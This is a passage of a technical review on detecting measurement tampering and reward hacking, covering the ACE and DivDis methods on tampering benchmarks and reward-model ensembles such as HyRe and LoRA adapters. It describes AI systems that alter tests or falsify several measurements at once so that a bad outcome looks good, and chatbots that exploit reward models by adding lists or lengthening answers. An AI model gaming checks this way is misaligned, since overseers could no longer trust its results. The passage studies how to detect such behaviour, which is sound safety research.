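MultiNLI has an obvious shortcut that a person can look for. A more worrying shortcut is success as people measure it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the possibility that an AI system manipulates several measurements at once so that they all indicate a good outcome that did not occur. For example, a coding system might alter the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. Detecting this is a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to output what it has computed internally.

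Their simplest dataset consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. The outcome of interest is whether the diamond is still there after a "robber" and a "protector" each run code. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already ensured that the shine and printout measurements will be positive, so all three are positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

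The data consist of a trusted set and an untrusted set. The trusted set represents simple situations that people fully understand, and its measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted set is harder and includes tampering. People training a detector have its measurements but may not use its true outcomes. A detector trained only on the trusted set could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all the measurements are positive", because the two always coincide there. The trusted set is thus the source data, the untrusted set is the target data, and the mix rate is close to the share of fake positives.

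| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Model used by Roger and colleagues | Fake positives in the untrusted training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 10% |
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story will reach its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions | Pythia, 1.4 billion | About 15% |
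| Text properties | A passage meets the last condition in a list | Whether a rewritten passage has positive emotions, predictions and film references | MPT, 7 billion | About 3% |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | CodeGen, 2 billion | 5% |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied the auditor's findings and the "true" outcomes. The datasets are fixed, so no model was trying to tamper with anything. In the vault dataset, Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering code themselves.

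The ACE experiments score a detector by its Real vs Fake AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive receives a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a high value does not indicate how many false alarms a detector would raise once a threshold is set.

One of the two simple baselines trains a detector on the trusted set and relies on it generalising to the outcome. The other trains a model to predict the measurements on both sets and uses its confidence that all of them are positive. On the stories, some trusted-set detectors scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones.

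Probing for evidence of tampering worked best on most of the datasets. Some tampering attempts fail and leave the measurements inconsistent, for instance with a positive shine reading and a negative hardness reading. Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe on its activations to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, and applied the probe to examples in which every measurement was positive. The technique relies on successful tampering resembling failed tampering in the model's activations.

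### ACE as a tampering detector

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on the first two datasets in the table, using a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model for the vault and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for the stories. They averaged each result over eight seeds and assumed a mix rate of 0.1, close to the share of fake positives.

The experiment on tampered measurements changes the ACE loss to use only the disagreement pattern (no, yes), in which the outcome head outputs "no" and the measurement head outputs "yes". There is no reason to tamper when the diamond is safe, so the two concepts should disagree only when the outcome is bad and the measurements look good. Using only this pattern also shows which head to keep without labels, because the head meant to detect the outcome is the one that outputs "no" when the two disagree. The change has no drawback here, but it depends on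 knowing in advance how the two concepts can differ. It would not work for "is true" and "is widely believed", which can disagree in both directions.

On the vault dataset, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.985, and ACE came within 0.01 of it. DivDis outperformed the baselines but not ACE.

On the stories, probing for evidence reached 0.961. ACE again came second, well above the baselines, and led DivDis by more than it had on the vault. Neither ACE nor DivDis has a published result for text properties or function correctness in this comparison.

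The same probing technique scored 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories in Roger and colleagues' earlier experiments. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how they trained the measurement predictor explain the change in scores, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results. A 10-point change for one technique makes it hard to interpret smaller gaps between techniques.

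The claim that attracts most attention is that ACE is competitive "*without* access to untrusted measurements". ACE's loss treats the untrusted examples as unlabelled, so it does not use the fact that the shine reading was positive and the hardness reading negative. Probing for evidence could not work without that information. However, Daniels and colleagues also trained a measurement predictor using Roger and colleagues' procedure, which uses the measurements on both the trusted and untrusted sets. Their description does not make clear whether ACE's heads started from this predictor or from the original language model. If the heads started from the predictor, the untrusted measurements had already shaped the features they used, and the claim is true only of the final stage of training.

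Doing without failed attempts could be an advantage, because a sufficiently capable system might never leave one behind. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could still work in that case. Their two datasets do not test this directly, because both include failed attempts that leave evidence. Text properties and function correctness would be more informative tests of ACE's advantage, since they lack strong evidence of this kind, according to Roger and colleagues. The lower bound on the mix rate would have to be set below 0.1 for these datasets, because the share of fake positives is about 3% in one and 5% in the other.

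### Whether the result shows that ACE scales

The experiments used one model with 350 million parameters and another with 1 billion, each on a different dataset, so a difference between their results could come from model size or from the task. Establishing a trend with size would require running ACE on the same dataset with several sizes of one model family.

Other techniques had already struggled on the harder datasets with larger models. With the 7-billion-parameter model on text properties, probing for evidence beat the baselines but did worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes. With the 2-billion-parameter model on function correctness, none of Roger and colleagues' techniques beat the simple baselines. The models had also predicted the measurements poorly, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.77 for individual measurements, compared with 0.97 on the vault. A model that can't predict whether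 a program will pass its tests may not represent whether the program is correct, in which case no choice of head can recover the answer.

Memory is also a practical problem, because ACE has to rank the inputs in a batch against each other, and a large model may fit only a few inputs in memory at a time. Daniels and colleagues therefore run the whole batch through the model once without computing gradients, the quantities used to update the weights, and then run it again in small pieces with gradients. This makes larger models feasible but adds computation at every step.

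*CoinRun* (2023), an earlier paper on ACE, made a bolder claim. It used a video game to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It concluded from one test environment that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation". The later results extend the idea to language models but are still far from supporting that claim.

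The standard for a useful detector has also changed. *RH-Detect* (2026) compared six language models as detectors of reward hacking, a broader category that includes tampering with the reward. The three best had AUROCs of about 0.96. The four stronger models were near the ceiling on reward tampering but did worst on a small set of cases in which a system exploited its environment. These figures come from different data and cannot be compared directly with ACE's, but they are a reason to compare ACE with simply asking a capable model. That comparison would be awkward on the generated stories, because the true outcomes there are GPT-4's answers to a direct question. For the harder case of tampering that neither people nor another trusted model can recognise, the benchmark is only an analogy.

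### Limits of the method and doubts about the benchmark

Daniels and colleagues name two main limitations. ACE is sensitive to the assumed mix rate, which they choose by an improvised method that takes many training runs. The heads can also disagree because of unrelated features while still fitting the source data. This may be more likely in tampering detection, because the untrusted examples not only contain tampering but are also harder than the trusted ones. One head could learn to output "no" for programs that merely look complicated. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that makes the network represent source and target data more similarly, but they have not yet combined this with ACE.

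The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method. The paper marks ACE as patent pending, and Aligned AI, Armstrong's start-up, funded part of the work. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent replication on the two remaining datasets would be stronger evidence than another favourable result from the same group.

Before the ACE paper appeared, Daniels had questioned how widely the benchmark applies. He welcomed it as a test of methods for overseeing AI systems, but thought that people could not build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want advanced systems to do. It is much harder to find several independent measures of whether a piece of research is sound than to put several sensors on a vault.

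Roger and colleagues require less than this objection may suggest, because the measurements need not come from separate instruments. A single video can be enough if faking it would mean reproducing many details consistently. Many jobs also have concrete results that appear quickly. If an AI system running a power station bought electricity instead of generating it, hiding this would require falsifying the station's fuel use, meters and accounts. An overseer could also treat a model's predictions about future observations as measurements, including predictions about tests that nobody has carried out. But this would not help with harm that takes years to appear, or with work whose quality people cannot judge until it is finished.

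## Reward models with many heads reweighted after training

DivDis and ACE train two or a few heads, and the user then keeps one. HyRe, short for hypothesis reweighting, trains a hundred heads, keeps them all and uses a few labels to set the weight of each. Its main tests are on reward models, where there may be no single right head to keep.

### What preference labels leave open

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, which should be higher for responses people prefer. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, then use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among the chatbot's answers.

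The usual loss for each pair, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets it out, is

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model gives a probability of 0.88 to the choice the person made, and the loss is 0.13. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons.

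The labels record which response someone chose but not why. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) gives the example of Reddit users who upvote posts for different hidden reasons. A predicted preference of 70% could also mean either that everyone chooses the first response 70% of the time, or that 70% of people always choose it and the rest never do.

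Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that a single reward function cannot fit such a divided population, however flexible it is. The lowest loss it can reach rises as the groups' preferences move apart. Suppose half the users always want the shorter answer and half always want the longer one. A single model does best by giving each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693 per pair, and more data will not lower that loss.

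In that example, "prefer short answers" and "prefer long answers" are each right for half the users. A reward model can also learn a rule that is right for nobody, such as scoring long answers highly because the better answers in its training data happened to be long.

### Setting the weights

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced HyRe in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. Two of them, Lee and Finn, had developed DivDis. The same team published a revised version of the paper in a journal as *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2026).

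The method starts with one pretrained network and attaches many heads, which all train together on the same general preference data. Later, a user supplies a few labelled pairs. The network processes these pairs once, and each head k receives the weight

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_i exp(−L_i),

where L_k is head k's total loss on the labelled pairs. For preference data, this is simply the number of pairs that the head got wrong. The final prediction is the weighted average Σ w_k f_k(x), and no weight inside the network changes. Here is the calculation for three heads with losses of 1, 2 and 4:

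| Head | Loss | exp(−loss) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.368 | 0.71 |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | 0.26 |
| C | 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Each additional mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. Mistakes accumulate, so the weights become less equal with more labels. If head A makes one fewer mistake than head B in every five pairs, it has 2.7 times B's weight after five pairs and 55 times after twenty.

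Lee and colleagues interpret the formula as a generalised form of Bayesian updating that starts from equal weights. Standard Bayesian updating would use the log loss instead of the number of mistakes, so a single odd example could dominate. For example, a head that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.001 would lose 99.9% of its weight relative to a head that gave it a probability of 1, whereas HyRe counts that mistake the same as any other.

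### Where the diversity comes from

HyRe trains its heads on the sum of their separate losses on the labelled data, with no disagreement term, so each head only has to fit the labels. The heads differ because of their architecture and random initialisation. Each head's output is the sum of a trainable part and a frozen part with random weights, called a prior network.

Suppose fitting a training example requires an output of 2. If one head's frozen part outputs 0.5 and another's outputs −1, their trainable parts have to learn to output 1.5 and 3, so that both heads give the same answer. On an unfamiliar input, the frozen parts also output different numbers, but the trainable parts may not have learned to cancel the difference. According to Lee and colleagues, heads trained on a shared network without these frozen parts would end up too similar.

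HyRe does not train its heads to disagree. Training tends to remove the differences between the heads on inputs like the labelled ones, and the frozen parts preserve some differences elsewhere. HyRe needs no target inputs during training, so nobody has to guess the mix rate. But it also cannot direct the disagreement towards the inputs or rules that matter.

Lee and colleagues considered explicit disagreement terms like the one in DivDis. Their early experiments suggested that such a term can outweigh the training labels and produce varied but inaccurate heads. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence against DivDis.

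Small heads can differ even when the rest of the network is frozen. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads, with 20,480 trainable weights in total, on a frozen Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the heads' disagreement reflects real variation in the preferences they learned.

It is less clear that HyRe's heads correspond to preferences a person might hold. The revised version reports the gap between the most and least accurate head on each of 21 test sets, which averages 73 percentage points. On one set about refusing offensive requests, the gap is 100 points, so one head was right about every pair and another wrong about every pair. These two could represent recognisable rules, such as "prefer refusals" and "prefer compliance". On a set of C++ programming problems, the gap is 79 points, so some head preferred the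 wrong program at least 79% of the time, which no user would want.

### Results on RewardBench

Lee and colleagues attached 100 heads to each of three existing reward models, two with about 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the heads added 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%. They trained for 5,000 steps, with 16 preference pairs per step, on UltraFeedback, a general dataset, and seem to have adjusted the shared network as well as the heads.

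The main test was RewardBench, a collection of 27 preference datasets that cover chat, safety and reasoning. HyRe received a few labelled pairs from each dataset and calculated separate weights for each dataset. The last two columns of the table show the best possible results for a single head and for a weighted mixture when the test answers are used to choose them.

| Original reward model | Original accuracy | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best single head | Best weights |
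|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

With ten labels per dataset, HyRe improved on the original models by 2.7, 1.3 and 1.0 points. The 8-billion-parameter model came within 0.1 points of a reward model with 70 billion parameters. However, HyRe needed 270 labels across the 27 datasets and had to be given the source dataset of each test pair, whereas the larger model was given neither.

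Comparisons with other ways of combining the heads are fairer. In one such test on RewardBench, a majority vote reached 83.7%. Using 40 labelled examples to fit the weights, an earlier method reached 84.5% and HyRe reached 87.7%.

The largest gain that Lee and colleagues claim is harder to interpret. Their introduction reports an average improvement of 20% for five personas over the previous best model with 2 billion parameters, but the experiments section describes ten synthetic personas and, separately, answers written for five levels of education. It shows the results only in graphs. One of the ten personas is a one-year-old boy, and it is unclear what would count as a correct prediction of his preferences.

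### Where reweighting helped little

Reweighting with a single label per dataset made the second model 1.9 points worse. Results were also poor on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, where many pairs come from LLMBar, a set that includes responses that look good but do not follow the instruction. Even with ten labels per dataset, both of the smaller models were about 2.5 points below their original accuracy in this category. Ten labels were not enough to find the best possible weights for the heads, which would have raised the models well above that original level, to 81.8% and 83.4%.

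Chat Hard is a more relevant test for DivDis's original problem than the overall average, because a superficial rule and the intended one conflict there. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, is also relevant because classifiers often learn to treat mentions of particular groups of people as a sign of toxicity. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 58.1% both with equal weights and after reweighting, while a method that used group information during training reached 75.3%.

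Reweighting also brought essentially no gain on product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suggest that these target data may be no more ambiguous than the training data. For CivilComments, another possible reason is that HyRe's weights depend on the total number of mistakes, which a small group has little effect on.

HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2% on tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, although results varied by several points between runs. With four or eight labels, it beat fine-tuning on the same labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as more labels were added. Unlike HyRe, which can only average its existing heads, fine-tuning can learn a new rule.

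Choosing pairs to label by how much the heads disagreed, rather than at random, made surprisingly little difference. With one label per dataset, accuracy on RewardBench went from 84.4% to 85.3% with random selection and 84.3% with selection by disagreement. After 40 labels, the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. One well-chosen label can be enough to choose between two heads, as in DivDis, but with HyRe's hundred heads it only separates those that got it right from those that got it wrong.

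### A weighted mixture or a single head

A single head is a mixture with a weight of 1 on that head and 0 on the rest, so the best mixture cannot do worse than the best single head when both are chosen using the test answers. On RewardBench, the best mixture scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher. The 2024 version listed the best mixture's results as those of the best single head, which made selecting a single head look more promising than it was. The revised version corrects this.

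Lee and colleagues also approximated selection by dividing the losses by a constant τ before calculating the weights. With τ = 0.01, one extra mistake practically eliminates a head. On ten of the RewardBench sets, this setting had an accuracy of 92.9% with either one or twenty labels per set. With the standard τ = 1, accuracy rose from 92.7% with one label to 93.7% with twenty. The two settings hardly differ after one label because all the heads that got it right are tied, so even τ = 0.01 averages many of them.

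Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging rather than from finding the right preference. Going from five heads to 100 raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.4% without any labels, while using 20 labels to reweight the 100 heads added only 1.3 points. Random prior networks introduce errors that differ from head to head, and averaging cancels many of them. Most RewardBench questions have a correct answer, so differences between users can't explain why the mixture did better.

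A mixture has a clearer purpose when users differ. Someone may want answers that are fairly short but include an example, and no single head may have learned that combination. Lee and colleagues tested one such trade-off on a dataset in which people judged responses either for helpfulness or for harmlessness. With equal weights, the heads were 66.3% accurate on helpfulness and 50.9% on harmlessness. One set of adapted weights raised harmlessness to 57.7% and lowered helpfulness to 64.2%. Another raised helpfulness to 68.4% and left harmlessness almost unchanged. (The 2024 version attributes each result to adaptation on the opposite goal, presumably by mistake.)

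Models fine-tuned for either goal scored about 73% on that goal but only about 32% on the other. Reweighting made a much smaller adjustment, which may suit a user who wants some of both.

When one rule is right and the other is wrong, a mixture can retain the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a flawed reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is what people actually want, s is a misleading feature and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose q measures accuracy, s measures length and α is 0.71. A short, accurate answer with q = 1 and s = 0 scores 0.71. A long, false one with q = 0 and s = 3 scores 0.29 × 3 = 0.87 and wins. Using q alone would have picked the accurate answer. Training a chatbot on the mixed score makes this worse, because the chatbot can continue to raise its score by writing longer answers after its accuracy has stopped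 improving.

The mixture is less dangerous for classifiers that answer yes or no. If the head for "is true" has a weight of 0.71 and the head for "is widely believed" has a weight of 0.29, a popular falsehood scores 0.29, and the classifier still rejects it, though with less confidence than is warranted.

But the number of heads that learned each rule also matters. Suppose 90 heads learned "is widely believed" and ten learned "is true", all with equal starting weights. Two labelled statements on which the rules disagree would raise the combined weight of the ten "is true" heads from 10% to 45%, and a third would raise it to 69%. Few labels are needed if somebody can find such statements, but if the rules disagree on only 5% of the available statements, a random sample would need about 60 to yield three.

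### Later reward models with several heads

Most later work on choosing among reward heads concerns differences between users. HyRe adds up the heads' losses, so a head that suits only some users is penalized on everyone else's labels. Shen and colleagues instead train the heads with one loss, computed from the weighted average of their probabilities.

If users are evenly split on a pair, and one head gives the marked choice a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.01, HyRe's loss is 4.62, compared with 1.39 if both heads were undecided. With equal weights, Shen and colleagues' loss is 0.693 in both cases, so the heads can specialise without raising the loss. Each head no longer has to fit all the source data, so the heads are models of different groups rather than rival hypotheses in the sense used so far.

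Shen and colleagues then train a small network to choose the weights from the prompt and a description of what the user wants. The network learns from labelled pairs using an exponential formula much like HyRe's, but once trained, it can assign weights in a new context without more labels. They report that the full method performs as well as methods that adapt to the user with labelled examples.

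*One Adapts to Any* (2026) also gives each user separate weights on a shared set of reward functions. It uses data from many users to find starting weights that can be adjusted with only a few labels. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) instead updates a small set of weights inside the model for each user, so the result does not have to be a combination of existing heads.

None of these methods reveals what a head has learned. One solution is to define the heads in advance, as in *ENCORE* (2025), where each head scores compliance with a named safety rule. Such heads are easy to interpret, but somebody has to think of the rules and label examples for each one.

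Other researchers use the heads' disagreement to decide which labels to collect. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds a small component to a reward model of about 9 billion parameters so that it can give up to 101 different scores for the same response, and uses the variation in scores to select responses for people to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does something similar with an ensemble of heads. Its loss includes a term that keeps the heads from collapsing to a single solution, so it is closer to explicit diversity training than HyRe is. Both methods train the reward model further on the new labels, whereas HyRe uses new labels only to weight its heads.

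HyRe's weights are never negative, which limits its use for choosing between a right rule and a wrong one. It can ignore a head that is wrong about every pair, but it can't reverse that head's answers to get the right ones. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino allow negative weights when they combine several models, and use a small set of reliable labels to decide whether to trust, ignore or reverse each model's score.

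Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, apply reweighting to questions that have a correct answer. Their reward model estimates the probability that a language model will correctly complete a partial solution. They train a separate network on labelled partial solutions to predict which heads are likely to be reliable for each new partial solution. The weights therefore vary with each input and require no labels when the model is in use.

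The estimates tend to be too high when the training data came from a stronger language model than the one now solving the problems. Qiao and colleagues therefore multiply each head's weight by exp(−r_k/β), where r_k is the head's estimate and β is a constant, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. If the three heads from the earlier table estimate 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their weighted average is 0.80, and the adjustment with β = 0.5 lowers it to 0.74.

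Qiao and colleagues report more accurate estimates and better solutions on problems that combine text and images. But the adjustment favours whichever head gives the lowest estimate, which helps only if the errors are mostly overestimates. It would also give more weight to a head that had wrongly learned to give low scores to an unusual but valid line of reasoning.

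## Repeated fine-tuning and adapters on one pretrained model

HyRe's heads all use the features that one shared network computes. Fine-tuning the model several times, or training a separate adapter each time, lets each predictor change those features. But the predictors still start from the same pretrained weights, so they may end up similar. Researchers have measured how far such runs diverge by chance, and a few have tried to make them diverge.

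### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs also used in the DivDis text experiment. Every run updated the whole network, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On held-out MultiNLI pairs, the fine-tuned models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

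The runs behaved very differently on HANS, a test set that includes sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment", so guessing would give 50%. On pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. These are the results for each kind of pair, with examples of the same form:

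| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence (not entailed) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The judge thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the judge. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The pilot near the judge thanked the poets. | The poets thanked the judge. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The pilots thanked the poet who the judge knew. | The poet thanked the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
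| Conjunction | The pilots thanked the judge and the poet. | The judge thanked the poet. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The judge was thanked by the pilot. | The judge thanked the pilot. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A run that relied entirely on the shortcut would score 0% on these pairs, and one that had learned the grammar would score 100%. Some runs scored close to 0%, but none came close to 100%. All 100 runs scored at least 93% on overlapping pairs where "entailment" was the right answer, so the better runs did not do better simply by avoiding that answer.

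Repeating the training did not help with passives, because all 100 runs made the same mistake almost every time. There were also 526 held-out MultiNLI pairs, out of 9,815, that every run got wrong. These include some of the few pairs in MultiNLI that contradict the shortcut.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that divided the same 100 models into a group that made some use of syntax and a group that treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. The two groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with worse solutions between them. This suggests that the models had learned different rules and weren't just making scattered errors. The image networks that Shah and colleagues trained from random weights had all learned the simplest feature, but BERT's pretraining may have made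 syntax easy enough to use that some runs learned to use it by chance.

Smaller differences between runs can be misleading. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. The smaller model's test-set error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The paper estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples, so most of the variation came from which examples were in the test set. The 15% of runs that did best on one held-out set were only 0.09 points better than average on another.

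For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation was real. But fine-tuning can be unstable, and some runs fit the labels too poorly to count as rival hypotheses. Neither explanation can account for the HANS results, where the runs differed by up to 50 points while their MultiNLI scores differed by about one.

### Changing the pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the models would vary more if the pretraining were repeated too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea on reward models. They pretrained Google's language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

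Comparing reward models requires some care, because two of them can give different scores and have identical preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses. A reward model can therefore add any amount C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x without changing its loss or its choices:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

Eisenstein and colleagues removed this freedom by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards zero. Without the penalty, taking the median or lowest score in an ensemble would be meaningless.

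The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 new summaries of the same post. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same summary.

| Size of T5 | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining |
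|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% |

Two reward models choosing at random among the 64 summaries would agree 1.6% of the time. Changing the pretraining seed clearly produced more disagreement than changing only the fine-tuning seed, although the gap was smaller for the largest model. Fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model agreed less as the model grew, both here and on a dialogue task, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has only one large pretrained model. However, several of the summaries may have been almost equally good, so two reward models could choose different ones while following much the same rule.

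The scores show more directly that models with the same pretraining share errors. When the largest reward models were used to choose the best of 64 summaries, the average score from the model that chose rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those from different pretraining runs gave them 2.35. Part of the apparent improvement came from the choosing model's errors, which models with the same pretraining were more likely to repeat.

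Averaging five reward models reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed in their fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with five that differed in their pretraining seed.

But all members of the ensemble shared some errors, even when they were pretrained with different seeds. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot on the average score, about half of its answers ended up containing lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had lists, and they were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. A model trained to summarize doubled the length of its summaries, while another, trained to write factually consistent summaries, learned to keep them short and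 leave out the numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all err in the same direction on outputs unlike the training data. If every member scores lists too highly, labels can't be used to select a member that doesn't. The evaluator can also share the ensemble's error. PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the reward training data, found more cases of reward hacking than the larger T5 model, which was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble.

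### Ensembles of LoRA adapters

Few researchers could repeat the pretraining of one of the largest models, but LoRA adapters make repeated fine-tuning cheap. With an adapter BA added to the fixed weights W, a layer computes

z_out = W z_in + B A z_in,

where z_in and z_out are the layer's input and output activations. If W is d by d, A is r by d and B is d by r, where r is the rank. With d = 4,096, five adapters of rank 8 have 5 × 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 327,680 trainable weights, or 2% of the number in W.

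Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so every adapter initially leaves the model unchanged. Any difference between two adapters' predictions therefore has to develop during training, whereas HyRe's heads have built-in random differences that training does not remove.

*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) combines adapters in the usual way, by averaging their predicted probabilities. Averaging can make the model's confidence more reliable, but it does not help identify the intended rule. For example, if one adapter accepts a popular falsehood with 95% confidence and another rejects it with 95% confidence, the average is 50%.

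An adapter can change the activations in every layer, whereas a head only uses the last layer's output. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles protected against reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads on a shared network. However, adapters take more compute, because the network must process the text separately for each adapter, while any number of heads can share one pass.

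### A diversity term on the adapters' weights

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that disagreement between ordinary LoRA reward adapters was a poor measure of uncertainty. They suspected that the adapters were too similar, so they added a term to the training objective to make them more diverse.

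The term stacks the A matrices of all N adapters into one tall matrix and rewards a high value of

‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F.

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in each of several perpendicular directions. The denominator is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by it ensures that making the adapters larger does not by itself raise the ratio.

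For example, in two adapters of rank 1, each A is a single row. If both rows have length 1 and are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is √2 ÷ √2 = 1. If the rows are instead perpendicular, both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 2 ÷ √2, or about 1.41. The term therefore favours adapters that respond to different directions in the activations.

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE penalise predictions, but this term depends only on weights, and adapters with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, one adapter could detect how often a claim appears in ordinary text and another how confidently people usually state it. Their A matrices might be perpendicular, yet both adapters could accept every popular falsehood. Two adapters with identical A matrices and opposite B matrices would push the layer's output in opposite directions, but the term counts them as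 copies because it does not include B.

The term may also have little effect at the start of training, because two random rows of 4,096 numbers are already almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. For small ranks, the ratio therefore starts close to its maximum, and the term's main effect must be to stop the adapters from aligning later.

Like the frozen parts of HyRe's heads, the term needs no unlabelled text but cannot direct the disagreement towards popular errors.

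Zhai and colleagues also apply the preference loss to the adapters' average score, not to each adapter's own score. Suppose one adapter scores the preferred response 5 points higher than the rejected one, and a second adapter scores it 1 point lower. The average difference is 2 points, so the loss is only 0.13, even though the second adapter scores the wrong response higher. As with Shen and colleagues' heads, some members of this ensemble may therefore not be rival hypotheses.

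The diversity term had a small effect on accuracy on held-out preferences. With five adapters on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0%. On a model with about 330 million parameters, accuracy was 69.7% with or without it. Zhai and colleagues also report the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was close to 0.5 for every method. A model that was 70% accurate and always 50% confident would have a gap of only 0.2, so these figures are hard to interpret.

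The evidence from reinforcement learning is better. Zhai and colleagues trained language models to maximise the reward score and compared the results with scores from a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, disagreement in the ordinary ensemble rose quickly and then stopped being informative. Disagreement rose more steadily in the ensemble with the diversity term.

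This disagreement helped only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted it from the reward. When they trained on the average score alone, the gold score eventually fell, even with diverse adapters. Subtracting the standard deviation of the adapters' scores prevented the fall on the summarisation task. But their final comparison was with a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so it does not show how much the diversity term contributed. The subtraction also does not correct an error that all the adapters share, such as overrating lists, because the standard deviation is then close to zero.

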